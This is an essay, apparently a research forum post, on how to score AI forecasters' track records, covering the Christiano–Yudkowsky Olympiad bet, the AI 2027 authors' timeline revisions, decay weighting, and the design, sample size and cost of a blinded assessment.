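Yudkowsky's best-known early predictions come from a period with no comparable tournament on AI, so people who defend or criticize them often have to describe the opinions of the time from memory. Gwern recalled that many people, even on a mailing list for AI enthusiasts, believed any AI would automatically be friendly and moral. He expected readers to find this hard to believe and ask for a citation. Another commenter remembered old interviews with about a dozen AI experts, only one of whom agreed that human-level AI might come within our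 lifetimes. These recollections are useful leads to original documents, but they don't give a probability, and people are more likely to remember the silliest opinions.

Sometimes the original text contains part of a baseline. In a 1999 essay, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. He wrote that he believed Eric Drexler, the field's best-known advocate, was by then saying about 2013, and he mentioned an older projection of around 2035. His guess was only three years earlier than the figure he attributed to Drexler, which makes the miss look less eccentric. But Drexler was also an enthusiast. Chemists and physicists in general may be a better baseline, and we don't know how far Yudkowsky was from their view. Neither comparison covers his expectation that the technology would cause human extinction.

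When an old prediction has no record of how likely informed people thought the event was, a scorer can calculate the result for several possible probabilities. Suppose a writer in 2000 gave a 50% chance to something that later happened. He earns 3.3 bits if informed people gave it 5%, 1.3 bits if they gave it 20%, and 0.3 bits if they gave it 40%. Researchers can then search letters, conference proceedings and mailing lists from the time for evidence of which probability was closest. Asking people today what experts would have said in 2000 is a poor substitute because of hindsight bias.

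### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

Prominent people with different views of AI rarely give probabilities for the same event, but Christiano and Yudkowsky did. The event involved the International Mathematical Olympiad, where pre-university students try to solve six very hard problems and about one in twelve wins gold. After an exchange in November 2021, Christiano set out the terms publicly in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold at one of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano treated as 16% when Yudkowsky didn't revise it.

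In July 2025 two companies reported gold-level results on the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced Google DeepMind's result. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind makes AI history with gold medal win* reports that the system scored 35 out of 42 within the contest's 4.5-hour time limit. Three former medallists, whom OpenAI had asked to grade its model's proofs, gave that model the same score.

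Even here the wording caused trouble, because both men had at some point mentioned the end of 2025 as the deadline, but Christiano's 8% was for an AI built before the contest. He explained the difference in the comments on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market later resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had, so he earned one bit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. Other baselines from 2022 give very different scores:

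| Baseline | Chance of gold | Yudkowsky (16%) | Christiano (8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | +2.8 bits | +1.8 bits |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | +0.9 bits | −0.1 bits |
| Early market price | 40% | −1.3 bits | −2.3 bits |

The comparison is rough because the tournament forecasts came several months after the bet was posted, and the market used play money and had just opened. Its price was 58% until one commenter bet it down to 40%. Still, the comparison shows that Yudkowsky's forecast could look impressive or poor depending on which contemporaries the scorer compares him with. People also disagreed at the time about what others in the field believed. One commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would give a probability higher than 16%, while Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would side with him.

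A reader who trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally beforehand, and took the bet at face value, would now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. One commenter thought that was far too much and suggested raising Yudkowsky's weight by about 5%. Christiano agreed that changing very little would be reasonable, since each of them had thought about the question for a few hours at most and he himself had never worked in the field. He also said that the bet hardly tested their deeper disagreements about AI, such as whether progress would be continuous.

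The result also depended partly on luck in which problems were set. Christiano had noted that an AI would have four chances to get an easy set. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems both systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any AI had solved.

Christiano expected the event to change his beliefs about AI much more than his opinion of Yudkowsky. He wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very rapid takeoff from 30% to 50%.

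Telling the two forecasters apart would take many such bets. If 16% were the correct probability every time, Yudkowsky would gain only 0.05 bits per bet on average, because he would usually lose a little and occasionally gain a lot. He would need about 87 independent bets to reach odds of 20 to 1 in his favor. Christiano said he would have liked more bets, including some on events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but they couldn't find any clear disagreements of that sort that would be settled in time.

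## How much old and revised predictions should count

Yudkowsky made the Olympiad bet in 2021, when he was in his forties. The oldest failed forecast on Garfinkel's list, that nanotechnology would cause extinction, dates from 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20. Anyone who combines his forecasts into a single record has to decide whether these two should count equally.

Habryka thought the old prediction should hardly count. He pointed out that Yudkowsky tells readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'". Another commenter answered that disavowing an opinion doesn't erase a bad prediction from your record. Habryka replied that the disavowal still matters, because we would trust Yudkowsky less if he had blamed bad luck and said he would predict the same thing again from the same evidence.

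In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel admits that it may be unfair to bring up such an old forecast. He brings it up mainly because it resembles Yudkowsky's current forecast about AI. He also doesn't think 20, Yudkowsky's age at the time, is all that young, and he expects the people he knows in their early twenties to keep much of their present style of thinking. In the discussion he added that we can generally judge only old predictions clearly, since nobody knows yet how a new argument about AI will hold up.

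Garfinkel is right about that, but a clear outcome makes us surer of the grade without making the prediction more relevant to how Yudkowsky thinks now.

A blanket disavowal has to cover successes as well as failures. A scorer who drops Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast because he disowned that period must also drop his 1999 guess that superhuman AI would arrive in 2020, which one commenter counted in his favour.

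### Four reasons to discount an old miss

People usually improve with age, so a scorer might give less weight to predictions they made when young. If she does, she should apply the same rule to everyone, such as counting anything written before the age of 25 at half weight. She should choose the age before reading anyone's record, because otherwise she could set the cutoff just after one person's worst mistake.

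A change of method is a better reason to give old predictions less weight. In a later essay, written as a dialogue, Yudkowsky says that almost nobody in 1999 put probability distributions on such forecasts, and that he hadn't yet learned about the psychology of judgement. If he now forecasts in a different way, his old results are weaker evidence of how well his new forecasts will do. The scorer should look for the difference in the forecasts themselves, because authors' accounts of their own methods are unreliable.

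The subject has changed as well. A mistake about moving atoms is weak evidence of how well someone understands neural networks. It is better evidence of how readily they infer a near date from a dramatic argument, which is the habit Garfinkel was criticizing.

A forecaster's admission of error is evidence that their method has changed, but it doesn't by itself make the old prediction less informative. If a scorer halves the prediction's weight because the forecaster was young, again because their method is new, and again because they admitted the error, the prediction will count for one-eighth of its original weight, although all three discounts may reflect the same change in the forecaster.

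### Evidence that someone learned

Garfinkel said he had looked for a post in which Yudkowsky explained what he had learned from years of expecting extinction by nanotechnology, and hadn't found one. Instead, he found writing in which Yudkowsky criticized his own early plans to build AI, mainly for ignoring how hard it would be to make the AI safe.

Habryka cited the dialogue, where Yudkowsky brings up "a certain teenaged futurist" and the dates he had predicted. Habryka read this as Yudkowsky plainly admitting he had been wrong. Yudkowsky praises his younger self for making errors that were easy to notice, instead of hiding the same bad reasoning behind a wide range of dates. That is to his credit, but the passage doesn't explain what was wrong with the reasoning about nanotechnology.

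Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, provides a more specific example. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* quotes him as writing in July 2022 that he had "badly underestimated progress" on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. At the same time, he moved his median date for AGI from about 2060 to about 2050. Because he named the questions he had got wrong and changed a related forecast by a stated amount, readers can check how he responded to his errors.

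Better forecasts afterwards are the best evidence that someone has learned from a mistake they admitted. If their 90% claims came true half the time before the admission and 85% of the time after it, on similarly hard questions, they probably learned something. This test is hard to apply to Yudkowsky because he has been reluctant to name years, so scorers have few later forecasts to compare with his early ones.

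### Decay weights

A scorer can reduce the weight of old predictions gradually. If a prediction is *a* years old and the half-life is *h* years, its weight is

w = 2^(−a/h)

and the weighted share right is the total weight of the correct predictions divided by the total weight of all of them.

Suppose a woman made ten predictions 25 years ago and got two right, then made ten more 5 years ago and got seven right. Without weights she has 9 out of 20, or 45%. With a half-life of 5 years, each old prediction has a weight of 1/32 and each recent one has a weight of 1/2. Her weighted share is

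(2 × 0.03125 + 7 × 0.5) / (10 × 0.03125 + 10 × 0.5) = 3.5625 / 5.3125 ≈ 67%

Unequal weights also reduce the information in the record. A common measure is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights.

| Half-life | Weight of an old prediction relative to a recent one | Share right | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decay | 1 | 45% | 20 |
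| 50 years | 0.76 | 48% | 19.6 |
| 20 years | 0.50 | 53% | 18.0 |
| 10 years | 0.25 | 60% | 14.7 |
| 5 years | 0.06 | 67% | 11.2 |

With the 5-year half-life, the ten old predictions together count for less than one recent prediction, and the standard error of the share rises from about 11 percentage points to about 14.

The woman's supporters will prefer the short half-life and her critics the long one, so the scorer has to choose one before seeing the grades. The scorer also shouldn't assume that the woman's improvement is real. If the nine correct predictions had been scattered at random among the 20, the two groups would differ by at least this much about 7% of the time.

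Decay weights discount long-range forecasts the most. A 30-year forecast that comes due today is 30 years old, so a 5-year half-life gives it a weight of 1/64. The weighted record will consist almost entirely of short-range predictions, even if readers want to know how well the person predicts decades ahead. Scorers should therefore report long-range forecasts separately.

### How long forecasting skill lasts

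The right half-life depends on how quickly skill changes. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner put the correlation between a forecaster's accuracy in one year of the Good Judgment Project and the next at roughly 0.65. About 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next. Some of this persistence may come from their working in teams.

The correlation of 0.65 between one year's scores and the next is not enough to determine how quickly old records lose their value. If the correlation shrank by the same factor every year, it would halve in about 1.6 years, and a record from 25 years ago would be almost useless. But one year's score is also a noisy measure of skill. If skill never changed and only noise kept the correlation below 1, it would be 0.65 between any two years, however far apart, and old records would deserve full weight. To distinguish these cases,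 researchers would have to follow the same people for much longer than the tournament lasted.

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, analysed two seasons of a later tournament. Psychological tests helped to predict a forecaster's accuracy when there were few results, but past accuracy became the better predictor as results accumulated. Most people who write about AI have few resolved predictions, so information other than their records probably still helps to predict their accuracy.

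*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) found that the most accurate forecasters in the Good Judgment Project made frequent, small updates, while less skilled ones tended to repeat their first answer or make rare, large changes. The frequent updaters looked at more information and improved over time. People who made small updates did better mostly because their first forecasts were good, so a poor forecaster couldn't catch up just by revising in smaller steps.

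Most of the tournament questions were about events less than a year away. Tetlock had earlier found that political experts' accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years ahead. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), he and his colleagues graded forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked as far as 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

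So expertise can help with forecasts over decades, at least on some subjects. But the researchers deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and AI changes faster. A good record on one-year forecasts is a reason to take someone's next one-year forecast seriously, but it is only weak evidence about their forecasts for 2050.

### How the AI 2027 authors changed their dates

Lifland and Kokotajlo publish revisions to their forecasts, so their forecasts are a good test of how to score revisions. The dates below are their median forecasts for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

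| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The last row subtracts the shift of about a year and a half given in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The authors had seen AI improve at coding faster than they expected. They moved their dates slightly earlier again in August 2026.

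Several newspapers overstated the retreat during 2025 by comparing the year the authors had considered most likely, 2027, with a later median. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario came out.

Part of any such delay comes simply from time passing. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI the same chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, with a median three years away. If a year passes without AGI, her median is still three years away, so its date moves a year later even though she hasn't changed her mind. Kokotajlo's median moved about three and a half years between January 2025 and January 2026, so most of that change was a real revision.

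His median moved later at all four revisions in that period, then started moving earlier. Forecasters who use all their information shouldn't be able to guess which way they will move next. A long run of changes in one direction can mean that a forecaster is reacting too slowly, but four changes are too few to tell. A wider range of dates isn't necessarily a mistake either. AI Futures Project told a reader that its uncertainty should shrink on average as data arrives, but could grow if AI came to seem further away.

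The largest change came in November 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

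All of the post's authors now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to a statement that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The post's authors give chances of 35% to 65% that the more demanding milestone in the table will arrive before 2028.

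If the 1.7 figure is right, the model's forecast gets a log score of −3.2 or worse. But METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true overall acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the most important evidence redacted, so outsiders can't check the estimate. A scorer should therefore mark the miss as provisional.

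A large revision is appropriate when the new evidence is strong, but thezvi thought many people were only now reacting to things they should have noticed months before. Kokotajlo's August forecast gives this complaint some support. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that the extra coding speed they got from AI was doubling about every three and a half months, but Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher. He had reason to be cautious, since employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. Thezvi also worried that some people were now going too far, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

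The episode also shows how quickly an interim grade can change. In April 2025 a model that Lifland had helped build gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he chose 2030 because he suspected the model had unknown flaws. In August 2026 AI Futures Project published his view that 2030 now looked more accurate. By November he expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Since the superhuman coder is an earlier milestone, that would make the model's date more accurate than his.

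### The first forecast, the last or the average

If AGI arrives in 2027, Kokotajlo's admirers will quote his January 2025 forecast, and his critics will quote the one he made a year later. A scorer needs a rule, set in advance, for which forecast counts.

Suppose AGI arrives at the end of 2030, and score each man by how many years his median was off. This is a fair way to score medians, because a forecaster gets the smallest expected error by giving her true one. Treating a bare year as the middle of that year, and each revision as starting in the month of its date, the errors are:

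| Forecast scored | Kokotajlo's error | Lifland's error |
|---|---|---|
| First, start of 2025 | 3.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Last, January 2026 | Less than 0.1 years | 4.0 years |
| Average error during 2025 | 1.9 years | 2.1 years |

Lifland's first forecast is more accurate than Kokotajlo's, Kokotajlo's last forecast is much more accurate than Lifland's, and the two are nearly equal on average. If AGI arrives at the end of 2027 instead, Kokotajlo's first forecast is off by half a year and his last by about three years, so his revisions during 2025 would have made him less accurate.

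Scoring the first forecast is the best way to measure how far ahead someone can see, but it gives no credit for learning. Scoring the last forecast favours whoever spoke most recently, even though someone who predicts AGI the day before it arrives has shown very little foresight. Averaging scores over time, as Metaculus does, rewards people for correcting a mistake early and stops anyone from improving their score afterwards by choosing which statement to quote.

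An average still depends on when each person started forecasting. Someone who began forecasting AGI in 2018, as Kokotajlo did with a median of about 2070, has early errors that a newcomer avoids. It is fairer to compare forecasts made the same number of years before the event, such as one, three and ten. For the same reason, Himmelstein and his colleagues accounted for how long before the outcome each forecast was made.

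The scorer should count all of Kokotajlo's medians for AGI as one prediction, whichever rule she uses, because one event will settle them all. She also has to check that the question stayed the same. In August 2026 AI Futures Project said that from then on its forecasts assumed AI would develop as fast as was technically feasible. Until then the authors hadn't settled whether to allow for government intervention, and some had been assuming there would be none. If governments or companies slow AI down, the later forecasts will be void, but some of the earlier ones may still count.

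## How a blinded assessment of one person's record could be designed

The design has to start from what the score is for, because a funder choosing between research projects and a student choosing whom to read want to know different things about the same forecaster. Without a clear purpose, a scorer can handle sampling, wording and hindsight carefully and still produce a score that isn't useful.

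### What the score is for

In the comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Ngo argued that experts are mainly useful for showing which ideas to take seriously, and that their exact probabilities matter much less. Shah replied that this view suits researchers, who have to come up with something new, but that people who must make decisions now need good probabilities too.

They then discussed a model in which a reader gives each expert a weight and spends that share of her money or time as the expert recommends. Ngo said the weights should ideally depend on how well the expert's past recommendations would have worked out. He imagined a version of Kurzweil who correctly predicts that computing power will drive AI progress but would give poor advice because he thinks individuals can't affect the future. Ngo also pointed out that someone would probably recommend working on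 nanotechnology whether he gave it a 50% or a 90% chance of arriving within a decade, so an inflated probability needn't lead to bad advice.

Shah agreed that the results of past advice would be a better guide if anyone could assess them without much noise, but he thought this was extremely hard. He wanted to judge each possible measure by how easy it is to apply as well as by how closely it tracks an expert's future impact. He gave rough marks out of ten, and Ngo replied with some of his own:

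| What to measure | Ease (Shah) | Link to future impact (Shah) | Link to future impact (Ngo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs and probabilities | 5 | 3 | 2 for calibrated probabilities, 3 for directionally correct beliefs |
| Coherence of the person's worldview | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Results of past recommendations | 1 | 7 | No mark |

Shah agreed that directionally correct beliefs, which lean the right way even if the confidence is wrong, matter more than calibration. He and Ngo disagreed most about coherence. Ngo argued that the people with the greatest impact often have strong, coherent views. Shah thought that nearly all experts are coherent, so coherence doesn't help in choosing between them. Ngo answered that experts become much less coherent outside their usual subject, for example when machine-learning researchers talk about AGI.

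These marks are guesses, but Shah is right that ease matters. Blinding makes it matter more. Raters can judge a single belief without knowing whose it is. Judging coherence would require reading much of a person's work, which would usually reveal the author. Judging past advice would require working out what would have happened if people had followed it. A blinded assessment is best suited to stated beliefs, and whoever runs it should say that it doesn't measure the quality of someone's advice.

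A scorer who cares more about direction than calibration should use a relative log score rather than count how often the forecaster leaned the right way. Someone who gives a 25% chance to disasters that others put at 5% can be exactly right even though three-quarters of them never happen, but a count would mark her wrong on all of those.

### Choosing the people and the statements

In *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see* (January 2025), Spicer asked forum users which forecasters he should assess. One commenter wanted him to choose, more or less at random, people who had made predictions about AI but weren't famous for them. The commenter could have suggested Gary Marcus, but only because they disagreed with Marcus and expected him to look bad. Spicer's team agreed that hand-picking would spoil a ranking of many thinkers, but still wanted to report on individuals whose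 records people would find especially useful.

A scorer can reasonably choose one person out of curiosity if she also assesses other people, chosen by a rule, for comparison. She could list everyone who published a similar amount about AI in the same years and draw a few names at random. This would test Habryka's claim that a critic could make anyone's past look bad. Ngo complained that people who say little have an advantage, and matching people by how much they wrote also reduces that advantage.

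The scorer then sets the range of material to sample from for each person, such as everything they published about AI between two dates, and extracts the statements using a written protocol, as Lehner and colleagues did. Another of Spicer's commenters asked for a database of exact wordings, or at least a large random sample. The scorer can provide both by publishing the full list of statements and then drawing a random sample from it. If she announces in advance which public lottery will determine the sample, nobody can suspect her of repeating the draw until she likes the result.

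The scorer should register the rules before the draw. According to Metaculus' *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking*, a platform that compares track records should ideally commit to its methods of scoring and analysis before it collects any data. Registration protects less when the predictions are old, because the scorer may already know which choices will help whom, for instance that starting in 2002 would leave out someone's worst mistake. Someone who hasn't read the work of the people being scored should therefore choose the dates, and the same dates should apply to everyone.

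A critic and a supporter of the person should write the rubric together, an arrangement psychologists call an adversarial collaboration. Christiano and Yudkowsky did something similar on a small scale when they settled the terms of their Olympiad bet before anyone knew the result. The critic and the supporter could each grade 20 practice statements by someone outside the study, discuss their disagreements and revise the rules until their grades mostly match. Practising on another person's predictions makes it harder for either of them to see which rules will help their side. If they can't agree on a rule, the scorer should publish the result under both versions.

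### Dividing the work

A scorer could extend Lehner and colleagues' split between readers and outcome judges to five roles:

| Role | What they see | What the scorer hides | What they produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractors | The full texts | Which statements the lottery will pick | A list of statements with their context |
| Readers | Passages by all the authors, mixed together | Names and, if possible, outcomes | The event, deadline and probability that each passage conveys |
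| Baseline group | The event, the year and articles from that year | The author, the forecast and, if possible, the outcome | The probability that informed people would have given |
| Outcome judges | A neutral description of the event | The author and the forecast | Happened, didn't happen or can't tell |
| Analyst | The numbers, with codes in place of names | Which code belongs to whom | The scores |

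The context that readers need may also contain clues about the author or the outcome. For example, the author may have since added a note at the top of an old essay disowning it, or may boast in a later essay about an earlier prediction. Someone has to remove these clues without changing the forecast.

An experiment described in *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* shows that this kind of editing is practical. An evaluator was judging historical claims that forecasters had commented on, including one about how the English Civil War affected merchants. The organizers gave her the facts from the comments but cut verdicts such as "Seems more likely to be true than not". After reaching her final estimate, she could read the full comments and predictions and revise it, but she never changed her estimate. This doesn't show whether the blinding mattered, because people may be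 reluctant to change an answer they have settled on. To find out, the organizers would have had to show the verdicts to a second evaluator from the start.

### Where blinding fails

Removing the name won't hide the author of a famous idea from either people or language models. Many readers who follow AI would recognize a passage about a "brain in a box in a basement" as Yudkowsky's.

The scorer can measure how often this happens by asking readers to guess the author after they have interpreted each passage. Suppose the passages come equally from four known authors, so that a random guess is right 25% of the time, and readers name the right author 60% of the time. If *k* is the share of passages they really recognize, then

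k + 0.25 × (1 − k) = 0.60

which gives a *k* of about 47%. The scorer could report a separate result for the passages that readers couldn't place. But these will mostly be the obscure predictions, and a person's obscure predictions may be better or worse than the famous ones.

Readers also can't forget what happened. People who know little about AI have less to forget, but they are less likely to know what a writer in 2001 meant by "seed AI". A glossary drawn from texts of the time would help them without revealing later events.

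The outcome judges have to know what happened, so the scorer needs to hide only the author and the forecast from them. Even a neutral question can give away the forecast. For example, a judge who is asked whether AI had surpassed people by 2010 could guess that someone had predicted it. The scorer can make the forecast harder to guess by mixing in questions about events that none of the authors predicted and events that they said would not happen.

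The extractors can't work blind because they need the original texts. An extractor who admires the author may skip an embarrassing sentence or word it more gently. Two people should therefore independently extract statements from the same texts, and the scorer should publish how often they chose the same statements.

If the budget allows, the scorer can also show the authors' names to a randomly chosen half of the readers. Any consistent difference between the two halves' readings shows how much the names affect them. If there is almost no difference, later scorers can leave the names visible.

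### How many predictions are needed

Suppose that in the long run one person gets 75% of her predictions right and a comparison figure gets 60%. The scorer wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference between two people who are equally good. The number of independent resolved predictions she needs from each person is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.40) / (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 149

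or about 150. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Smaller differences need far more. To tell 65% from 60%, she would need nearly 1,500 predictions from each person.

Mistaken verdicts also raise the number of predictions needed. If the outcome judges get one verdict in ten wrong at random, the two people will appear right 70% and 58% of the time. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 12, and the scorer needs about 247 predictions from each person instead of 149.

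Predictions about the same subject also tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose that 150 statements come in 15 groups of ten, and that the correlation within each group is 0.3. They then carry as much information as

150 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 41

independent statements. With only 41 from each person, the scorer would detect the difference between 75% and 60% about 31% of the time. She can make up for this by drawing more statements, but it is more efficient to take a few from each of many subjects:

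| Statements per subject | Subjects needed | Statements needed per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 98 | 195 |
| 5 | 66 | 330 |
| 10 | 56 | 555 |

Some statements will turn out to be unusable. If 21% are, as in the study by Lehner and colleagues, a scorer who needs 195 usable statements should draw about 250.

Few people have made many checkable predictions about AI. If someone has made 50 independent predictions and got 38 right, the 95% confidence interval for their long-run accuracy runs from about 63% to 86%. That is enough to show that they do better than a coin flip, but not to distinguish a fairly good forecaster from an excellent one. The scorer should publish the interval and avoid ranking people whose intervals overlap heavily.

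### What it would cost

Arb's work took eight person-weeks without separate groups of readers and judges. Spicer thought that repeating it on other people with the same rigour would be very expensive.

A blinded assessment of 250 statements from one person and 250 from a single comparison figure would take roughly eight and a half person-weeks. Three readers spending five minutes each on every statement would need 125 hours in total. Two judges spending 13 minutes each on every outcome, the average that Bosse and colleagues reported for carefully worded questions, would need about 217 hours. The estimate excludes gathering texts, extracting statements and estimating baselines. Each further comparison figure would add more than four person-weeks. Vague old predictions would probably take longer to assess.

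Texts by people who write about AI should be easier to collect, because most of their work is already online. Spicer expected some other collections to be easier to analyse than the writings of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein.

The work could still be worthwhile for a large funder. In Shah's example, lowering an expert's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 redirects 20% of the resources. For someone with $10 million to spend, that is $2 million, far more than several months of raters' pay. Ngo objected that extra money would make little difference to AI safety because nobody knew how to use it well. Shah replied that the weights also affect what newcomers learn and how people use political influence. But the assessment is worthwhile only if it is precise enough to justify changing the weight, and 50 predictions often won't provide that precision.

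A scorer should begin with a pilot of about 30 statements per person. If most of them are undecidable, or the readers recognize nearly every author, she can stop after a week or two.

### Whether public scoring deters bold claims

One commenter on Garfinkel's post worried that people would dismiss someone's later arguments because of an earlier mistake. Ambitious projects often require years of work on an idea that may be wrong, and the commenter thought fewer people would attempt them if failure also damaged their reputation. Another commenter answered that banning such posts would do more harm. Bensinger preferred even poor discussion of people's records to none, but he argued that forecasts would become less accurate if leading researchers debated whom to trust instead of debating AI itself.

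Public scoring could plausibly prevent some bold claims, though nobody in the discussion had evidence of how many. The risk depends partly on what the scorer publishes. If she reports only the share of predictions that came true, people can protect themselves by predicting the obvious, which doesn't work if she reports a relative score.

People can also avoid being marked wrong by making vague statements. A random sample of everything they wrote would include these statements, and the judges would mark them as undecided. The results would then distinguish someone with 12 hits, 8 misses and 40 undecided statements from someone with 36 hits and 24 misses, although both were right in 60% of the cases the judges could decide. Similarly, if a person included for comparison made no checkable predictions, the scorer should list them as having no record, so that readers don't take the absence of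 misses as evidence of accuracy.

The person being assessed should have a chance to reply before the outcome judges start work. Yudkowsky didn't have time to review Garfinkel's post or correct any inaccuracies in it. A scorer could send the person the list of readings some weeks ahead and let them point to passages that the readers missed. The readers would still decide on each reading.
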